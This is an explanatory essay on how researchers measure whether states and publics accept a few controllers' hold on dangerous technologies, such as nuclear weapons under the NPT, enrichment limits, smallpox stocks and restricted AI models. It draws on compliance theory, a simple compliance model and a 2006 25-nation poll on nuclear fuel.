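# Measuring whether states and publics accept control of dangerous technologies by a few

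## What acceptance means, and who is asked to accept what

A few states and companies hold technologies that could do great harm, and they decide who else may have them. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. Others are uranium enrichment plants, the last official stocks of smallpox virus and, more recently, the most capable AI models. Political scientists, lawyers and survey researchers have tried to find out whether everyone else thinks this control is justified. Here, *controllers* are the states or companies that hold a hazardous capability and decide who gets access to it. *Non-controlling parties* are the states, publics and other stakeholders whom the capability affects but who have no say in that decision.

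The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, shows why it is hard to tell whether states accept control of a dangerous technology by a few. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and every other member promises never to acquire one. Nearly every state belongs. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, a press release on the members' 2026 meeting, puts the membership at 191, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. But complaints about the treaty are also widespread. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. A conference paper, *The future legitimacy of the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2025), describes the NPT as based on "a grand injustice". The 2026 meeting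 closed in May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row, and Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported experts' view that the treaty continues with diminished legitimacy.

Neither the membership figure nor the complaints can show whether governments think the treaty is justified. A government might stay and complain because it thinks the treaty is justified and wants the five to keep their side of it, or because it thinks the treaty is a swindle but fears the consequences of leaving.

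### Acceptance and the things that resemble it

A party accepts an arrangement when it judges, for reasons other than fear of punishment, that the controllers' special position is rightful or at least justified. The judgement can be grudging or conditional. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) describes the treaty as an agreement to temporary discrimination, which nuclear disarmament was supposed to correct. A government that joined on that understanding may accept the special position of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states as a stage on the way to abolition but reject it as a permanent arrangement. Its answer to whether it accepts their position could therefore depend on how long that position is meant to last.

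Compliance means following the arrangement's rules, whatever the motive. A country with no centrifuges or reactors complies with a ban on building nuclear bombs regardless of what it thinks of the ban. Acquiescence means going along with the arrangement without judging it justified, out of fear, dependence, resignation or the lack of a better option.

A state may consent to an arrangement without judging it acceptable, or may change its judgement later. The 1995 extension of the NPT, for example, still binds the treaty's members, but it is poor evidence of what their governments thought of the position of the five nuclear-weapon states, even at the time. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. They extended it indefinitely, by consensus. Pretorius and Sauer cite research that attributes this outcome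 to American pressure on reluctant states and to months of lobbying by the nuclear-weapon states. South African diplomats were drafting a proposal for a limited extension until two weeks before the conference; a commission led by the American and South African vice-presidents, Al Gore and Thabo Mbeki, then helped to move the country to indefinite extension. The members also attached a package of disarmament goals and a resolution on the Middle East, which suggests that many of them were uneasy about what they were agreeing to.

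Approving of the controllers' performance is also different from accepting their control. Citizens who think their government is incompetent seldom conclude that it has no right to govern. Conversely, a state could admire a foreign laboratory's safety record and still deny that the laboratory has any right to keep a dangerous virus. Performance matters to acceptance where a party has made it a condition. Most non-nuclear members of the NPT say they made disarmament a condition, so their complaints about its slow pace bear on acceptance, whereas complaints about a badly run meeting would not.

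### Why a party keeps to the rules

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd set out three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment by a stronger party (coercion), a calculation that obeying is in one's interest (self-interest), and the belief that one ought to obey (legitimacy). Under the NPT, a government might forgo nuclear weapons because it expects sanctions or air strikes if it tries to build them, because its neighbours forgo them too and an arms race would leave everyone worse off, or because it thinks the spread of such weapons is wrong and the rule against it is binding. Inspections can't distinguish these reasons, because inspectors would find no weapons programme in any of the three cases.

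Coercion and self-interest are more alike than they seem, since complying for either reason is a form of prudence. Hurd distinguishes them by the result. Coercion leaves a party worse off than it was before the threat, while a self-interested party ends up better off than under any other option available to it, even if someone else has removed some of its options. A supplier that sells reactor fuel only to countries that give up enrichment is close to the boundary, because the buyer gains by signing but the supplier set the options.

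Hurd expects a social order to look different depending on why its members comply. If they are coerced, the enforcers spend heavily on surveillance, and compliance drops when nobody is watching. If they comply out of self-interest, they keep recalculating and leave when a better offer appears. If they see the rules as legitimate, they obey by default and deliberate only about breaking them. These are ideal types, and real arrangements mix them. The NPT's inspections fit the coercive pattern, but a state that believes in the treaty also wants its neighbours' plants inspected.

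Hurd disputes the common idea that a rule shows its legitimacy when a state obeys it against its own interests. He calls this inconsistent, because a party that has internalised a rule has revised its idea of its interests and feels no conflict. This makes it hard to measure acceptance by what a state sacrifices, since a government that no longer wants nuclear weapons doesn't see going without them as a sacrifice.

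Hurd argues that coercion is as hard to prove as legitimacy, because nobody can directly observe a government's motives. Explanations that treat power as sufficient therefore set the burden of proof unevenly when they presume coercion until someone demonstrates belief. A chapter titled *Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* comes close to treating power as sufficient. It attributes the regime's stability, despite frequent charges of inequality, injustice and hypocrisy, mainly to a set of bargains shaped by structural and coercive power, among other kinds.

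Habit should be added to Hurd's three reasons for compliance. Thomas (2013), in *The Concept of Legitimacy and International Law*, takes the idea from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that people mostly act half-consciously, without a clear sense of why. A foreign ministry that has filed the same nuclear declarations for forty years may have no opinion on whether it should. Hurd treats habitual compliance as the form legitimacy takes once a party has internalised it. Thomas separates the two because a habit can begin in fear or self-interest as easily as in conviction, and warns against inferring legitimacy from public acquiescence alone. Thomas's approach is safer for measurement. Hurd accepts that most social structures start from coercion or self-interest and that some gain legitimacy later, so a finding about motives in 1970 may be wrong for the same states today.

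### Justified, or believed to be justified

Writers use the word "legitimacy" both for whether five states ought to have nuclear weapons, which is a question for moral and legal argument, and for whether other states think they ought to, which is a question about beliefs that evidence can bear on. This causes a good deal of confusion. Thomas separates legal legitimacy (a legal duty to support or submit), moral legitimacy (a moral duty to do so) and social legitimacy (some audience's belief that one of those duties holds).

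Scherz and Zysset's *The UN Security Council, Normative Legitimacy and the Challenge of Specificity* addresses the moral question. It asks whether the Council's purpose, powers and procedures give states sufficient reason to comply, in a way compatible with everyone's equal autonomy, and it judges the Council's membership structure a severe problem. A poll of governments could not confirm or refute that judgment. Weber, by contrast, treats legitimacy as a social fact, a belief that people hold and that helps explain why they obey.

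The political theorist David Beetham objected that believing a power relation is legitimate does not make it so; people must be able to justify it by their own beliefs. He asks whether power follows rules, whether shared beliefs can support those rules, and whether people express consent through their actions. Pretorius and Sauer apply his scheme to the NPT and say that they do not survey what non-nuclear states believe. They compare what the treaty has delivered with what its members expected of it, find a widening gap, and conclude that its legitimacy is eroding. Their conclusion could be right even if every foreign ministry sincerely believed in the treaty. Thomas replies that Beetham and Weber are addressing different questions. This seems correct, because one can ask whether a belief exists without asking whether it is well founded.

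Surveys, speeches, votes and conduct are evidence about belief, so researchers who use them to measure acceptance are measuring only social legitimacy. Beetham's point is still useful, because the reasons for acceptance affect whether it lasts. A government that accepts the five because it expects them to disarm could withdraw its acceptance if they don't, and a researcher who records the acceptance without the reason will not anticipate the change. The sociologist Mark Suchman built something of this into his definition, which Hurd adopts. He defines legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of some community. Researchers can measure that perception by asking people about those standards.

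### What is there to accept?

The question "Do you accept the NPT?" combines at least three questions. A party can judge separately whether anyone should restrict the capability at all, whether these particular actors should hold it, and whether the terms on which others share its benefits are fair. Thomas illustrates the general point with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people condemned as illegitimate while still recognising the United States as a legitimate state and major power.

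The distinction changes how to read complaints about the NPT. States that voted for the 2017 ban plainly accept restriction, since they want a stricter rule than the NPT contains, but they reject the exception for the five nuclear-weapon states. A government that is refused reactor technology may object seriously to the terms of trade but not to the five's arsenals. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) places the continuing disputes in disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which correspond roughly to the holders, the restriction and the terms.

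The failed review conferences are weaker evidence about acceptance than they appear. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The 2026 dispute was over language that faulted Iran. Controllers caused two of the three breakdowns, and none of the disputes was about whether the non-nuclear members accept the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon states.

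### Whose acceptance?

Governments speak and vote for states, and most of the literature examines only governments. Hurd assumes that a state is a single actor that can feel obliged to follow a legitimate rule, and he admits that this is contentious. South Africa in 1995 shows why. Its diplomats and its political leaders were heading for different positions within weeks of the same vote, and the record contains only the position that prevailed.

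Elites are the officials, legislators, scientists, military officers and executives who know the arrangement at first hand. Their private views may differ from the positions they defend in public. The general public may never have heard of the arrangement, so survey questions about it may partly create the opinions they record. The public's views still matter because voters in a democracy can punish a government for following a rule they resent or breaking one they value.

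A researcher has to choose among these audiences, and the choice affects the answer. Thomas cites Henry Kissinger's view that an international order is legitimate once all the major powers accept its basic arrangements. By that definition, the controllers' own agreement would be enough to make their control legitimate. The audience for world trade rules, by contrast, widened over time. For decades only trade officials, diplomats and specialists counted, until the rules extended to public health and the environment and outsiders began to contest them.

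### The arrangements

Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the non-nuclear members renounce nuclear weapons, and under Article III they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Most of the non-nuclear members read Article VI as a promise to disarm, though the five nuclear-weapon states can read it as a promise only to negotiate. Article X lets a member withdraw. Pretorius and Sauer note that a quarter of the UN's members voted against the treaty or abstained in 1968.

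**Limits on uranium enrichment.** About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and weapons typically about 90, and the same centrifuges can produce both. The NPT does not forbid enrichment, so the limits come from supplier states, bilateral deals and sometimes force. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich, in exchange for nuclear cooperation. Iran has refused to give up enrichment. The Indian Express' *UN Conference to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, from May 2026, reports Iran's claim that it enriched to near weapons grade for civilian purposes only. It also reports the American claim that the war which began that February was meant to keep Iran from getting a bomb.

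**Export-control groups.** Governments of countries that make sensitive equipment agree among themselves what can be sold and to whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 participating governments and decides by consensus. Similar groups cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials. Buyers outside a group have no vote on which goods it controls. Exceptions to the rules cause particular resentment. Pretorius and Sauer argue that the 2005 American deal to provide nuclear supplies to India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, violated Article III of that treaty.

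**The smallpox repositories.** After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over. Two official stocks remain, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Russia. The WHO inspects both sites and must approve their research on the virus. Its member states have agreed in principle that the two laboratories should destroy their stocks, but have repeatedly postponed the date. The other states could collectively withhold their agreement through the WHO, whereas buyers have no such forum in the export-control groups.

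**Restricted AI models.** Some companies withhold their most capable models, or release them with some abilities blocked, and give fuller access to customers and testers they choose. They usually cite the risk that the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No treaty gives these companies control over access, and the governments and firms that want access never consented to it. The practice is also too new for habit to explain much of whatever acceptance it has. Access to such models became openly disputed in 2026.

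### Why the Security Council supplies a method

The most useful precedent for measuring acceptance of a privileged few comes from research on the Security Council. Its five permanent members, who can each veto the Council's substantive decisions, are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. This overlap is partly historical and partly chance, since the founding states signed the UN Charter in June 1945, weeks before the first nuclear test, and the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat only in 1971. The rest of the world still faces the same five holders of special rights in both settings, and states have debated the Council's conduct in public for decades.

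Binder and Heupel, in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (2015), collected statements evaluating the Council from the General Assembly's debates on its annual reports between 1991 and 2009, in which nearly every UN member spoke at some point. They counted a favourable statement as conferring legitimacy and a critical one as withholding it. They also sorted the statements by whether they concerned the Council's adherence to its legal mandate, the fairness of its procedures, or its effectiveness. They chose speeches because compliance and the absence of open resistance have too many explanations other than legitimacy. Critical statements far outnumbered favourable ones.

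The procedure carries over fairly well to hazardous technologies, because members of the NPT, the WHO and the IAEA also make speeches about arrangements they did not design. Sorting objections by their grounds helps separate disapproval of the controllers' performance from rejection of their position. The fit is imperfect because a complaint about a decision of the fifteen-member Council need not be a complaint about its five permanent members. Nuclear-weapon status under the NPT is a standing exemption from a rule, so a speech against it is aimed more directly at the privilege. In both settings the speakers are diplomats under instruction, so the method does not measure what publics accept.

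## Why compliance and silence are weak evidence of acceptance

Binder and Heupel set compliance and silence aside because both are ambiguous evidence of acceptance. Speeches and votes are ambiguous in the same way, since governments also speak and vote for a purpose, so every measure of acceptance has to account for that.

### What an act shows about what a state wants

Researchers see only what a government does and says, so Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, separates preferences from strategies. An actor's preferences are its ranking of the possible outcomes. Its strategy is how it pursues the best outcome it can get, given its power, its information and how it expects others to react. Conduct reflects both, so actors with very different preferences can act the same way.

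Frieden gives the example of a firm that wants protection from foreign competitors. The firm prefers an import quota to a tariff, and a tariff to free trade. The government prefers free trade. It would grant a tariff to avoid refusing a constituent, but it would refuse a quota. So the firm asks for a tariff and gets one. An observer who inferred preferences from behavior would wrongly conclude that the firm prefers tariffs to quotas and that the government prefers tariffs to free trade.

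Signatures on the NPT are ambiguous in the same way, because a government might sign if it most wants general disarmament, or if it most wants its own bomb but fears the penalty.

Public statements have the same weakness. Frieden points out that a country that wants a territorial compromise may sound intransigent because it thinks toughness will bring the other side to settle. German leaders said they wanted peace in the 1930s, and a scholar who took them at their word would repeat the mistake of many British and French policy makers. Frieden also warns against inferring a preference from some behaviour and then using that preference to explain the same behaviour. It would be circular to infer from the NPT's large membership that states accept the treaty, and then to cite their acceptance as the reason so many belong.

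Frieden would rather deduce preferences from theory and observable traits. For example, one might expect less profitable firms to want more protection. Similarly, a state's neighbours, alliances and trade would give some idea of how much it stood to gain from a bomb. But he admits there are few theories of what whole nations prefer. Geography is also a poor guide to what a government thinks is rightful, so this approach can at best estimate the other reasons for complying and attribute any compliance they don't explain to acceptance.

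O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, thinks this scepticism goes too far. He argues that evidence about motives is imperfect, like all evidence, but that researchers can still use it to choose between rival explanations. He also objects that Frieden treats preferences as essential to explanation while telling scholars not to observe them. That overstates Frieden's position, since Frieden allows that observation is sometimes the best method available and that archives and interviews can be more accurate than public statements. O'Mahoney is more cautious than Frieden about archives, and denies that private settings systematically favour the truth. An official writing to colleagues may indeed have as much reason to misrepresent their motives as one addressing the General Assembly. O'Mahoney's argument is about individuals, and he leaves aside whether a state can have reasons in the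 same sense.

### A simple model of compliance

A small model makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a state could acquire a dangerous capability and has to decide whether to keep to an arrangement that forbids it. Let *g* be what the state gains from the arrangement, such as reactor fuel or neighbours who also abstain. Let *p* be the penalty it avoids by complying, *l* the weight it gives to the arrangement being rightful, and *v* the value of the capability. If the state thinks the arrangement is wrongful, *l* is negative. The state complies if

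*g* + *p* + *l* ≥ *v*

Someone who sees the state comply and knows *v*, *g* and *p* can conclude only that *l* is at least *v* − *g* − *p*.

If *v* = 10, *g* = 4 and the penalty *p* = 8 (all invented values), compliance shows only that *l* is at least −2. A state devoted to the arrangement would comply, but so would one that considered it mildly unjust. If the penalty were 3, compliance would show that *l* is at least 3, so the state must give the arrangement some positive weight. Other things equal, compliance is most informative where penalties are weak.

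Breaking the rules is stronger evidence of rejection when the penalty is higher. A state that defies a penalty of 8 must have an *l* below −2, so it thinks the arrangement is wrongful. A state that defies a penalty of only 3 has an *l* below 3, so it might still think the arrangement somewhat rightful, though not enough to go without the capability.

These conclusions depend on knowing *p*, which is difficult because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. If a researcher knows only that the penalty is between 3 and 8, the minimum value of *l* could be anywhere from −2 to 3. The researcher then couldn't tell from compliance even whether the state thought the arrangement rightful or wrongful.

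The model leaves out states that couldn't acquire the capability if they tried, whose compliance is no evidence of acceptance. It also treats *l* and *v* as separate, and they may not be. Hurd argued that a party that internalises a rule may stop wanting what the rule forbids. A government that has come to see nuclear weapons as abhorrent might put *v* at zero. With *g* = 4 and *p* = 3, its compliance would show only that *l* is at least −7, so the model can miss even very firm acceptance.

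It also does not always make sense to ask for the one reason why a state complied. O'Mahoney observes that an actor may have several overlapping reasons and need all of them to act. A state with *g* = 4, *p* = 3, *l* = 3 and *v* = 10 is in this position, because it would break the rules if any one of the three reasons were weaker. It would be equally misleading to say that this state complies out of fear or out of conviction.

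### When the rules require little

When judging whether compliance shows acceptance, what a state would gain by breaking a rule matters as much as the penalty. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) made this case against the managerial school, a group of scholars that included the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The group had found that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Although compliance is most informative where penalties are weak, this finding is poor evidence that states accept the rules if they had little to gain by breaking them.

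Downs and his co-authors object that states choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They compare the managerial scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

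A treaty's *depth* is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent and agree to cut it. As the cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Where enforcement is weak, then, we should expect mostly shallow treaties and widespread compliance with them.

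Evidence from arms control fits fairly well with the idea that states often comply because a treaty requires little of them. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II allowed the two countries' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Compliance with such terms reveals little about what either government thought of them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which experts considered the most ambitious treaty, also had the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers came close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent over its announced size.

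The agreements that fit worst are the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and START, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Both required deep cuts but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer", but they suggest that the cuts look deep only by comparison with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This explanation works better for START, signed in 1991, than for the missile treaty, which Soviet leaders signed in 1987, when their system was still in place.

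In the model, a shallow treaty has a low *v*. If the penalty is still 3 and the gain still 4, but *v*, the capability's worth to the state, is only 5, then compliance shows only that *l* is at least −2. That is the same result as when the penalty was 8 and the capability was worth 10. So weak penalties make compliance informative only if the state is giving up something it wants, and many members of the NPT may never have wanted a bomb.

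The managerial scholars have a good point about violations, however, most of which they attribute to ambiguous wording, limited administrative capacity, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. A state that fails to declare its nuclear material may have nobody trained to count it. If so, a breach isn't reliable evidence of rejection either, and the model's inference from defiance to rejection holds only for deliberate breaches.

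### Silence

Those who lack control often don't object, and controllers may take their silence as consent. The political scientist James Scott spent 1978 to 1980 in a Malaysian rice-farming community of 70 households. In *Weapons of the weak* (1985), he rejected a Marxist explanation that the poor seldom rebel because they have absorbed their rulers' view of the world. If that explanation were right, their silence would reflect a kind of acceptance, however the rulers had produced it.

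The Anarchist Library's *Interview with James C. Scott* describes villagers who never openly challenged their landlords or the tax collectors but effectively undermined the tax system. In an essay, Scott lists the usual methods of people who can't safely defy anyone openly, including foot-dragging, pilfering, feigned ignorance and "false compliance". He later used the term "public transcript" for the deference that subordinates perform, and "hidden transcript" for what they say out of their superiors' hearing. Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts* explains that the hidden transcript surfaces during conflicts.

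*Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, a reassessment of Scott's work, highlights two points that matter for measurement. Dominant classes often don't know what the people below them are doing, so controllers who report that nobody minds the arrangement are poor witnesses. Scott also gave little importance to principled motives. A villager who hides part of the harvest from the tax collector may think the tax unjust or may just be hungry. Quiet evasion is therefore ambiguous too, and anyone who treats every form filed late as resistance will overcount it. Scott could interpret evasion better because he lived in the village long enough for people to trust him, which few students of foreign ministries can manage.

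Governments are also less helpless than tenant farmers, and their diplomats complain about the NPT at every meeting. Scott's argument therefore applies better to governments that rely on a nuclear-weapon state for protection, fuel or credit than to the membership as a whole.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described how social or political pressure leads people to publicly express views they do not hold, which he called *preference falsification*. He argued that people deciding what to say weigh the effect on the outcome, the effect on their reputation and the satisfaction of being honest. One person's voice rarely changes the outcome, so people often choose what to say based on how it will affect their reputation.

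Scott's villagers know what their neighbours really think, but Kuran's falsifiers may each mistake everyone else's pretence for sincere agreement. This makes public agreement fragile, as the sudden collapse of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989 showed. It also means that an observer can learn little from silence. Suppose five states all privately resent an arrangement. The first will object regardless of the others, the second once one other state has objected, the third once two have, and so on, so all five end up objecting. If the second state were slightly more timid and waited for two others, only the first would object. All five would resent the arrangement as much as before, but an observer would see one objector and four apparently contented members.

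Pressure can also produce false complaints. A government that is comfortable with the NPT may denounce it alongside its regional group because staying silent would look disloyal. When surveying individuals, researchers can partly avoid this problem, for instance with list experiments, which hide each person's answer to the sensitive question. They have no equivalent method for a foreign ministry, and it isn't obvious that a government has a sincere private opinion in the way a person does. Kuran's theory applies more directly to the ministers, officials and voters whose views the government's position is supposed to represent.

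### How far an observation should move belief

Compliance and silence are still some evidence of acceptance, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is how many times as probable an observation is if the party accepts the arrangement as if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds of acceptance by this ratio gives the updated odds. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts from even odds that the state accepts the arrangement.

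| Observation | Probability if the state accepts | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in acceptance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It complies | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
| It breaks the rules | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 25% |
| It performs a costly voluntary act | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| It performs no such act | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |

Compliance is only weak evidence that a state accepts the arrangement, because most states that reject it would comply too. Making a sacrifice to support the arrangement is strong evidence, even though most accepting states never do so, because states that don't accept it hardly ever would.

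The figure of 0.85 reflects the penalties, the gains and the low value of the capability to most states. If the penalties were weak enough that only half of non-accepting states complied, the same observation would raise the probability of acceptance to 66 per cent.

Repeated compliance adds little evidence of acceptance when the acts share a cause. Ten independent acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would raise belief in acceptance from 50 to about 75 per cent. But ten years of compliance by one state are not independent, since the same threat or indifference may explain them all. In that case, the tenth year adds almost nothing to the first. Counting treaty members likewise adds little if one powerful ally brought them in together.

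How strongly a sacrifice indicates acceptance depends on whether the state made it voluntarily. The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium, but the United States offered nuclear cooperation in return. If such a reward raised a non-accepting state's chance of making the promise from 0.05 to 0.30, the promise would raise the estimated probability that the state accepts control only from 50 to 57 per cent. Researchers seldom have data to estimate these chances, so they can agree about what a state did and still draw very different conclusions.

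### Does perceived unfairness change what states do?

All of this assumes that a government's view of what is rightful has some influence on its conduct. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, describes a dispute over whether it does between liberal supporters of nuclear arms control and its conservative critics. The liberals think perceived inequities undermine the NPT's legitimacy and so its long-term survival. The critics think governments decide about nuclear weapons on security grounds, and that India, Iran and North Korea would have sought them however faithfully the nuclear powers had kept their promises. Some critics regard complaints about fairness as a cynical excuse for acquiring dangerous capabilities.

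Tannenwald sides with the liberals. She answers the charge of cynicism by pointing out that states with no interest in building weapons regularly make the same complaints. Those states can't be making excuses for seeking a bomb, but they might be making excuses for something else, such as avoiding the expense of inspections.

She also considers the possibility that the complaints are "cheap talk", since the regime has lasted for decades in spite of them. She replies that non-nuclear states that support the treaty refuse to do more for it. They have resisted stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and plans to put fuel production under multinational control, and the nuclear powers can't get them to care more about violations by Iran and North Korea. A Brazilian delegate told one preparatory meeting that members should avoid anything that would further widen the imbalance between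 nuclear and non-nuclear states.

Tannenwald acknowledges that security and economic motives may play a part in these refusals, but she finds strong evidence that states refuse new measures because they consider them unfair rather than ineffective. This comparison omits the most likely rival explanation, that the measures would work but would disadvantage the refusing state.

In her own cases, self-interest is hard to rule out as a motive. South Korean leaders thought it unfair that the United States let Japan and Europe enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel but not South Korea. They also wanted those technologies so that their country could become a global nuclear supplier. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting because a promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction had not been held. It resented the broken promise, but such a zone would also disarm its nuclear-armed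 neighbour. Pakistan, which isn't a party to the NPT, blocked negotiations on a treaty to end production of material for bombs and objected to the "discriminatory waiver" that let India buy nuclear supplies. In the same statement, it complained that India's stockpile would grow to the detriment of Pakistani security.

Tannenwald would say that these examples support her, because she thinks fairness is often part of what governments mean by security, so the two can't be set against each other. She may well be right, but this makes her claim harder to test, since no refusal could then count as a case of interest alone. A better test would keep the burden the same and change only the fairness of the terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention subjects all its members to the same inspection rules, while inspections under the NPT are compulsory for some members and voluntary for the five recognized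 nuclear-weapon states. If the same governments accepted intrusive visits to their chemical plants but refused comparable visits to their reactors at similar cost, that would be hard to explain without fairness.

The critics and Tannenwald are also partly explaining different decisions. The critics focus on the few states that decided to build a bomb, where *v* is very large and resentment could hardly change the outcome. Tannenwald focuses on the many states that have to decide whether to accept another round of inspections, where the stakes are smaller and a state loses little by refusing. A modest sense of injustice could determine whether a state accepts inspections even if it has no effect on whether a state builds a bomb. If so, researchers who want to detect acceptance should look at what states do when a controller asks for additional help and can't easily punish a refusal.

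### Authority without belief

States might also defer willingly and consistently to a privileged few without anyone believing that the privilege is fair. Erik Voeten made a similar argument in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). He observed that since the Gulf War of 1991, governments had behaved as if going to war without the Council's approval would harm them. This was puzzling if legitimacy comes from law or morality, because the Council applies the law inconsistently and its procedures are hard to defend as fair.

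Voeten's solution is to treat the Council as a pact among elites. Other states want to cooperate with the United States when it keeps within limits and to resist it together when it does not. No state can do much alone, so each needs to know when the others will think a limit has been crossed. The Council's decisions give them a common signal. Governments and citizens take an authorisation as a sign that the consequences of a war will be tolerable, and a refusal as a sign that others may resist. Each state pays attention because it expects the rest to do so. In the compliance model, the benefit of coordination falls under *g*, and *l* could be zero for every state involved.

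The account also applies to hazardous technologies. Governments might treat the NPT as the line between tolerable and intolerable nuclear programmes merely because everyone else does and no other line is available. They would then support action against a violator even if they thought the five nuclear-weapon states had no right to their weapons.

Those who think belief matters can reply that coordination doesn't explain why states settled on this signal. Each government may expect the others to listen to the Council because they share a sense that it is the proper body to decide. They can also cite the complaints about legality and fair procedure in the speeches that Binder and Heupel collected, which would have little point if only coordination mattered. Voeten's side can answer that governments may complain about fairness to bargain for more influence, whether or not fairness affects their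 willingness to defer. O'Mahoney counts the argument over the source of the Council's power, whether the information it reveals or its normative legitimacy, among the debates that are fundamentally about actors' reasons.

When a state can ignore a decision without others noticing, a government that defers only because it expects others to defer has no reason to comply, but one that believes in the body's right to decide still does. Wars are so public that they provide few such cases. Export licences and laboratory work are easier to hide, so they are better for distinguishing belief from coordination, although the secrecy also makes evidence harder to collect.

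## Opinion surveys of publics and elites

The simplest way to find out whether people accept an arrangement is to ask them. One advantage over studying conduct is that respondents usually have nothing to fear from their answers. A government may keep to the NPT to avoid the penalty for breaking it, but a shopkeeper in Nairobi faces no penalty for telling an interviewer that the treaty is unfair. The drawback is that the shopkeeper also gives up nothing by endorsing a restriction, and may have had no view of it until the interviewer asked.

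Pollsters have rarely asked people directly whether they accept control of a dangerous technology by a few. Instead, they have asked who should be free to make nuclear fuel, whether a country should join a ban on nuclear weapons, and whom people trust to regulate AI. How much acceptance an answer implies depends on the exact question.

### The 2006 poll on nuclear fuel

The BBC World Service (2006) commissioned one of the closest attempts to measure whether publics accept control of a dangerous technology by a few, while the Security Council wanted Iran to stop producing nuclear fuel. The polling firm GlobeScan and the University of Maryland's Program on International Policy Attitudes organised interviews with 27,407 people in 25 countries between May and July 2006. Before mentioning Iran, the interviewers presented two positions and asked respondents which was closer to their own.

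Respondents to BBC World Service's *25 Nation Poll on Iran* were given two positions on nuclear fuel. One was that "All countries should be free to produce nuclear fuel" under UN supervision, because nuclear energy is their right and they should not need to rely on others for it. The other was that the UN "should try to stop new countries from producing nuclear fuel", because it can be developed for weapons, but should provide them with the fuel they need. On average, 52 per cent chose the restriction and 33 per cent chose freedom to produce.

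| Percentage choosing each position | Stop new producers, supply them with fuel | All free to produce | Neither, depends or no answer | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76 | 22 | 2 | Major cities |
| Germany | 63 | 28 | 8 | National |
| Brazil | 60 | 28 | 13 | Urban |
| United States | 56 | 29 | 14 | National |
| Indonesia | 45 | 46 | 8 | Major cities |
| China | 42 | 44 | 13 | Urban |
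| Egypt | 39 | 49 | 11 | Urban |
| Turkey | 29 | 51 | 20 | Urban |
| India | 29 | 25 | 46 | National |
| Average of all 25 countries | 52 | 33 | 14 | |
| Average of the 18 without nuclear weapons | 54 | 33 | 13 | |

The last row bears most directly on acceptance. It averages the published figures for 18 countries, leaving out India, Israel and the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Support for the restriction was slightly higher in the 18 than in the seven excluded countries, where it averaged 48 per cent. One would expect the opposite if publics without nuclear weapons resented limits on who may have the technology. But nuclear weapons are not quite the right dividing line for fuel, since Germany and Brazil had enrichment plants but no weapons. Leaving those two out as well barely changes the result, which becomes 53 to 34.

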